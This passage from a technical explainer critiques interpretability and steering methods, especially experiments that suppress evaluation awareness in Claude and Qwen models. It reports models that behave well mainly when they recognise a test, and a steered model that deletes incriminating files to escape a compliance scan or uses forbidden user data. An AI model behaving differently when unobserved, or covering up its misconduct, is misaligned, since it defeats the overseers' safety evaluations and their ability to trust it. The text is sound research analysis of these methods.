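The training and test sentences had names in common. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in the two sets, the flexible map no longer worked for a 410-million-parameter model with random weights, so it had evidently depended on the particular names. For the trained model, the flexible map still worked perfectly and a rotation worked reasonably well.

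But a harder split will not always separate the two cases. In the comparison task, the items are lists of random decimal numbers, so the test inputs are almost certainly all new. The best flexible map still exceeded 80% accuracy on a random network, where guessing would give about 50%. It could not have done this by remembering individual inputs. It more likely learned something about comparing items, which is the computation the researcher wanted to find in the network. A held-out test can show that an alignment follows a general rule, but the map may have learned that rule itself instead of finding it in the network.

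A large training set can also hide the flexibility that the theorem describes. For a third algorithm, which stores the first item itself, accuracy stayed near 50% with every map. When trained on 1.28 million examples, the flexible map could not exceed 55% even on those examples, but when trained on only 1,000, it fitted more than 99% of them. A low score, like a high one, can therefore reflect the map's capacity.

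Tanyel and Ayvaz found that testing on new examples does not remove inflated effects from rotations either. On new RAVEL prompts, DAS with cross-entropy exceeded the total effect in 223 of the 224 cases where a single direction could clearly do so. A direction that pushes every example too far will also push new examples of the same kind too far. The excess often disappeared when the test sentences had a different construction or template.

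### Restricting the map or changing the target

Sutter and colleagues suggest restricting the map to rotations when there is reason to believe the network represents the relevant variables linearly. This rules out the answer table, and in their experiments the accuracy of rotations followed the model's progress during training more closely than the accuracy of flexible maps did. They admit they can't justify this choice formally. Some recurrent networks store sequences in a non-linear form, which a rotation could miss. Without a reason to assume linearity, a researcher has to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity, and researchers who debated the size of probes never agreed on how to do that.

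The restriction also does not guarantee that the effect comes from the network. Even with rotations, Sutter and colleagues sometimes measured an interchange accuracy higher than the model's accuracy on the task. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that a single direction is enough to produce an excess.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) examines which changes of representation preserve an alignment that is already correct. An answer could help researchers judge how much freedom a map can safely have. But the theory takes the algorithm and its alignment with the network as given, so it cannot show that a particular alignment is correct.

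Bao and colleagues (2026) argue that training an edit to maximise a probability encourages overfitting. Their method, CDAS, patches as DAS does but trains the edit so that the patched run reproduces the model's full next-word distribution on the other input. If the model gives the intended answer a probability of 0.6 on that input, an edit that raises it to 0.9 has a higher loss than one that matches the distribution.

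When Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this loss at the last state before the output, the median effect in each model was 0.91–1.06 times the total effect, compared with 1.64–3.00 times for cross-entropy. Individual cases still ranged from −0.15 to 1.95. Inside the network, the loss helped much less. Whole-state patching had no effect at 4,630 sites, but CDAS produced an effect at 3,720 of them and cross-entropy at 4,300. CDAS trains the edit to match the output of the complete run on the other input, even at a site that contributes nothing to that output, so training still rewards edits that change the answer.

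## Steering a model's belief that it is being tested

Steering vectors usually come from a difference between hidden states or from a separate network's features, so no training process has tuned them to change the output. But researchers choose how strongly to apply them and may pick the strength with the clearest effect, which matters when developers use steering to judge whether a model is safe.

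Evaluation awareness is a language model's recognition that a prompt is a test. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass its safety evaluations and still cause harm once deployed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model.

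Counting how often a model mentions being tested can miss awareness that it doesn't voice. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in 2.3% of cases and Opus 4.5 in 11.0%. When the institute asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the tests and Opus 4.5 identified 12.5%. Developers therefore also suppress hidden-state directions linked to recognising a test and check whether the model behaves worse.

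### Fourteen vectors

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), the company's safety assessment of that model, describes such an experiment. The researchers chose 14 vectors that they suspected represented or supported evaluation awareness.

Four vectors came from contrasting prompts. For one of them, the researchers ran the model on "The following is a fictional scenario." and "The following is a real scenario.", and subtracted the second prompt's hidden state at the final token from the first's. The other three contrasted a hypothetical situation with the current one, testing with an ordinary conversation, and testing with no description.

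The other ten were directions of sparse autoencoder features. Four of these features had become more active on misalignment tests as training progressed, and the researchers labelled them "Fake or suspicious content", "Fictional content and entities", "Machine-generated text" and "Rationalism and AI safety". They found the other six by methods such as looking for features that were active when the model mentioned being tested. One of these was labelled "Living in a simulation or dream".

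The researchers inhibited a vector by subtracting a multiple of it from the hidden state at every token position. They scaled all the feature vectors to the same length, a fixed multiple of the average hidden state's length at that layer. They multiplied the contrast vectors by a shared coefficient, which left their lengths unequal. With a coefficient of 3, for example, contrast vectors of length 2 and 6 would produce edits of length 6 and 18.

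Inhibition also differs from erasure. Suppose a feature has a value of 3 at one token and 0 at another, and an edit subtracts 5 along its direction. Erasure would set both values to 0, while inhibition pushes them towards −2 and −5. Sparse autoencoder features normally have values of zero or more, so subtracting even a vector that represents exactly the intended concept can produce an off-distribution state.

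### Honeypots and random features

The main test used 100 honeypots, scenarios that give the model a chance to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence against itself. The researchers recorded whether the model mentioned being tested and whether it took the misaligned action.

| Model and edit | Mentions being tested | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no edit | Over 80% | 0% |
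| Sonnet 4.5, concept vector inhibited | Significantly less often for every vector | 0–5% for most vectors, 8–9% at most |
| Sonnet 4.5, steered along a random feature | Smaller reductions | 0% for all ten features |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no edit | – | About 11% |

With 100 prompts, a rate of 1% is a single response, so the weaker concept vectors, unlike the strongest, are hard to distinguish from no edit. Random features of the same length as the concept features produced no misaligned actions in about 1,000 runs, which is good evidence that a large edit in an arbitrary direction does not cause such actions.

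Ten features are a small sample, though. If one unrelated feature in ten could cause misaligned actions, ten random choices would miss all of them about 35% of the time. The control also does not match the lengths of the contrast vectors. The researchers picked some concept features because they were active on these prompts, whereas most random features would be inactive. Inhibiting an active feature may disrupt the response more, whatever the feature represents. A stricter control would use features that are just as active on honeypots but unrelated to testing, such as features for document formatting.

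The effect was smaller or absent in other tests. On 50 research sabotage prompts, Sonnet 4.5 always mentioned being tested and never took a misaligned action. With inhibition, it took misaligned actions on one or a few of the prompts, while an unedited Sonnet 4 did so on more than 40%. On a test about financial crimes, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested only 10% of the time. Inhibition with some vectors reduced this further, but the model still took no misaligned actions.

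Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness, but that the model is also better aligned than Sonnet 4. The comparison may be unfair to either model, because Sonnet 4 was unedited and may have recognised some tests too, while the edits could have damaged Sonnet 4.5 in other ways. An earlier training snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the edits. Nearly every vector stopped it from mentioning tests at all, and some raised its rate of misaligned actions on the honeypots above Sonnet 4's.

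Anthropic has since repeated the experiment, including in its cards for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) and Claude Mythos Preview (2026). For Claude Opus 4.6, it found "modest increases" in certain kinds of misbehaviour, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026), Anthropic writes that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but that evaluation awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

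### Why the edited model might behave worse

Developers worry that the edited model behaves differently because it no longer treats the scenario as a test and now acts as it would in real use.

The vector may also represent something that is only correlated with testing, as can happen with probes. Inhibiting "Fake or suspicious content" might make a model less sensitive to signs of fraud within the scenario, whether or not it detects the test. A deployed model would still have that sensitivity, so the result would not be a reason to expect it to behave worse.

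The edit may also have damaged the model's reasoning, so that it carries out any task it is given without considering the consequences.

One of the honeypots shows how hard these are to tell apart. In this scenario, the model works for a company and has been leaking the company's techniques to students. A compliance scan is coming, and a maintenance window would let the model delete the incriminating files without a record. The unedited model refused. When the contrast between testing and conversation was inhibited, the model replied "I'd be happy to help with the overnight processing tasks!" and deleted the files.

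The unedited response had not mentioned a test, so Anthropic takes the change as suggestive evidence that the model was aware of the test without saying so. But the edited model also did not discuss whether to delete the files, something Claude usually does when it misbehaves without an edit. Anthropic suggests that the edit may have led the model to take every available action without weighing the ethics, or may have degraded its reasoning.

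The cheerful reply suggests another problem with the vector. Inhibiting it pushes the state away from testing and towards the other prompt, "The Assistant is an AI having a conversation with a user," even though the honeypot is an automated message. The edit may therefore have made the model more obliging as well as less aware of being tested.

Anthropic also tried the edits in 50 longer scenarios run by an auditing model. Inhibiting "Fake or suspicious content" or the contrast between fiction and reality increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects were much larger than those of random features. Most of the bad behaviour was compliance with harmful instructions, and the model did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own. A loss of suspicion could explain this about as well as a loss of evaluation awareness.

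Simple confusion cannot explain all of these cases. In one scenario, the edited model trained a content filter on user data marked "DO NOT USE" and stated that doing so violated company policy. The edit may still have impaired its judgement in subtler ways.

Anthropic thinks its vectors are unlikely to combine evaluation awareness with ethics, because the contrasting prompts do not mention good or bad behaviour and the features do not appear to represent ethics. This is reasonable, but it does not rule out that the vectors combine evaluation awareness with fiction and suspicion, which appear in the labels.

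### Evidence from unedited runs

To see whether the features matter without steering, the researchers generated ten responses to each honeypot with the earlier snapshot. Among responses that did not mention a test, the activity of the four features that had grown during training predicted misaligned actions slightly better than chance. The features' activity on the prompt alone was an even weaker predictor.

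Features measured on the response might only reflect what the model has already written, a problem the prompt-only result avoids. But the ten responses to a honeypot share the same prompt, so any predictive power must come from differences between honeypots. A more blatant invitation to commit fraud could activate the suspicion feature and also be easier to refuse, even if the feature did not cause the refusal.

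Another experiment amplified the differences between two models without editing any hidden states. For each possible next token, the researchers computed

amplified logit = new logit + α × (new logit − old logit)

If a word has a logit of 2 in Sonnet 4.5 and 1 in Sonnet 4, its amplified logit is 3 when α is 1. Amplification made the model mention being tested more frequently and often earlier, including in some scenarios where Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that awareness can be present without appearing in the text. But the method magnifies every difference between the models, and it also made the responses blunter.

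### Separating the explanations

Steering with random vectors of the same length can reveal damage that any large edit would cause, but a concept vector might be unusually damaging for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Testing the steered model on unrelated tasks would help detect this, especially if the tasks required as much planning as the honeypots.

Reversing the vector is another way to test whether steering damages the model. If inhibiting awareness makes a model behave worse, strengthening it should make the model behave better, whereas damage is unlikely to improve behavior. The test can't show an improvement in Sonnet 4.5, whose misbehavior rate on the honeypots was already 0%, but it could in the earlier snapshot, whose rate was slightly above zero.

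Neither check separates evaluation awareness from suspicion, because adding and subtracting a suspicion vector could also have opposite effects. To separate them, researchers need prompts that offer the same opportunity for misconduct but that the model does not treat as tests. Inhibiting awareness should hardly change behaviour on these prompts, while inhibiting suspicion still might.

The financial crimes test comes closest. The model rarely mentioned being tested there, and inhibition caused no misaligned actions. This result would be expected if the vectors acted through awareness of being tested, but also if the model refused financial crimes firmly enough to keep refusing when it no longer suspected a test. And because the model can suspect a test without saying so, a low rate of remarks does not guarantee that it treated these prompts as real.

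The published results make it unlikely that just any edit of this size causes misaligned actions on the honeypots, but they do not show that the concept vectors work by changing whether the model recognises a test.

### Models trained to give themselves away

Nobody knows in advance how Claude should behave once it stops recognising a test. Hua and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training a model to behave in a known way in each setting. According to Donnelly and colleagues, the model writes type hints in Python code (notes saying what kind of value a variable holds) during evaluations but not in deployment. It treats any interaction with a particular fictional company as an evaluation. Steering it towards deployment made its behaviour less like its behaviour in evaluations.

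Type hints have no obvious connection to ethics or suspicion, so a vector that only made the model less cautious should not stop it from writing them. Damage to the model could be harder to rule out, because a damaged model might also leave out optional parts of its code.

Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognises a test. They first fine-tuned it on 164,470 synthetic documents about fictional models that do this, then trained it not to discuss tests or the symbol in its reasoning. Unlike the earlier model, which recognised tests from a company's name, this one has to recognise them from features of the prompt.

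They steered the model in both directions with a contrast vector from Hua and colleagues. For comparison, they told the model in the system prompt that it was or was not being evaluated. The table gives the percentage of responses that contained the symbol.

| Prompts | No edit | Steered to evaluation | Steered to deployment | Told it is an evaluation | Told it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 90.6 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
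| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 63.2 | 62.6 | 37.9 | 83.3 | 0.9 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 40.8 | 0.2 | 94.3 | 0.0 |
| WildChat (user conversations) | 14.8 | 37.5 | 0.9 | 62.1 | 0.2 |

Steering towards evaluation made the symbol about eight times as common on HarmBench, which general damage to the model is unlikely to do. Steering towards deployment nearly eliminated the symbol on HarmBench and WildChat but left it in 90.6% of responses to MMLU. A sentence in the system prompt reduced that figure to 0.1%, so the model could stop using the symbol on these questions.

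The vector thus had little effect on the prompts where the model recognised tests most reliably. If the same happened in a safety assessment, researchers might see no change in behaviour and conclude that awareness of being tested did not matter, when the edit had failed to suppress it. This could happen even if the model mentioned tests less often, since it could still recognise them without saying so.

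Telling the model that it was deployed also had little effect, and the symbol still appeared in 98.3% of MMLU responses. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a model can be deployed and under evaluation at the same time. A vector that contrasts the two may therefore also capture other differences between them, as may Anthropic's contrast between testing and conversation.

The trained model is a particularly poor guide to honeypots. Its use of the symbol correlated with the base model's remarks about test-like questions (rank correlation 0.42) but not with the base model's remarks about a prompt's suspicious intent (−0.09). On Agentic Misalignment, a set of scenarios about AI agents that turn against their employers, the symbol appeared in only 0.4% of responses, even with a statement in the system prompt that this was an evaluation.

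### Vectors that steer but do not predict

Donnelly and colleagues also used the steering vector as a probe on the hidden state just before the model began its reasoning, to predict whether the symbol would appear. On WildChat, the probe's AUROC was 0.477, slightly worse than guessing, although steering with the same vector could move the symbol's rate of appearance anywhere from 0.9% to 37.5%. The probe was also close to chance on two sets of prompts chosen to study evaluation awareness. It scored 0.931 on BBH, but there the first word of the prompt predicted the symbol better, at 0.973.

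The probe read one layer at one position, while the steering covered six layers, so awareness may have been visible along this vector at another layer or position. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a vector's ability to steer the model as evidence that the model's ordinary decisions vary along it. A contrast vector based on Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 did no better on WildChat.

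*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) validates its steering vectors on a separate data set. It averages the projections onto the vector over all tokens in each prompt, then plots how far the AUROC is from 0.5 at each layer, so an AUROC of 0.2 scores the same as 0.8. Both mean that the layer separates tests from other prompts, but at 0.2 the vector points the wrong way on the new data, and a researcher who added it to strengthen evaluation awareness might weaken it.

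Donnelly and colleagues cite Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), who found that steering test awareness changed safety-related behaviour by different amounts, and even in different directions, depending on the model. They also cite Knecht and colleagues (2026), who added or removed explicit statements of awareness in the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on the answers.

### How strong is too strong?

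A weak edit may have no visible effect, and a strong one can make the output incoherent. Anthropic adjusted the strength by hand to get the largest observable effect without serious degradation, and needed a lower strength for the long audits than for the honeypots. It used a classifier to exclude garbled responses, but a fluent response can still reflect impaired reasoning. Anthropic calls for more systematic ways to choose the strength and measure degradation.

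The strength at a single layer can also understate the total edit. Donnelly and colleagues added a vector with 10% of the hidden state's length at each of six layers when steering towards evaluation, and 12% when steering towards deployment. They chose these settings because they changed the symbol's frequency most without reducing the model's performance. The residual stream carries each addition forward, so if the state's length stayed constant and all six vectors pointed the same way, they would add up to 60% or 72% of that length.

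Steering at moderate strength does not guarantee a specific effect either. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering GPT-OSS-20b with features related to sycophancy, the tendency to please the user, raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering with features related to scheming. Models fine-tuned to be more sycophantic also appeared better at detecting signs of a test, so sycophancy and evaluation awareness may really be linked. But a researcher who tried only one of the two concepts could easily overestimate its particular role.

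A model might also detect the steering itself and infer that it is being tested. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to report when someone had added a vector to their hidden states. The best one detected 95.5% of the edits, named the concept in 71.2% of cases, and raised no false alarms on unedited runs. In later layers, different vectors produced a signal along a shared direction. These models had special training, so the result does not show that Claude can detect steering. If a model could, an edit meant to hide a test might instead reveal it. Random vectors would be a useful control because they should trigger the same signal.

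### Moving steered states back

Moving each steered state back towards natural ones, as Luo, Feng and colleagues do with their diffusion model, can limit degradation. But Liu and Chen found that edits can look natural and still work through hidden pathways.

Moving a steered state back into the range of natural states also cannot remove changes in features that correlate with evaluation awareness, such as fiction or suspicion. Ordinary stories and suspicious emails produce natural states too, so a steered state could look entirely normal and still differ from the original in these features as well as in evaluation awareness.

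A further difficulty is that Sonnet 4.5 recognises most honeypots as tests. Suppose awareness readings on unsteered honeypots range from 2 to 6, and steering lowers one reading from 4 to −1. Moving the steered state to the nearest natural honeypot state would raise the reading to about 2. If the model then behaved well again, the researcher would not know whether she had repaired damage from the steering or restored the model's awareness of being tested. To find out, she would need natural states with low awareness from similar scenarios, which are hard to collect if the model recognises most of those as tests too.
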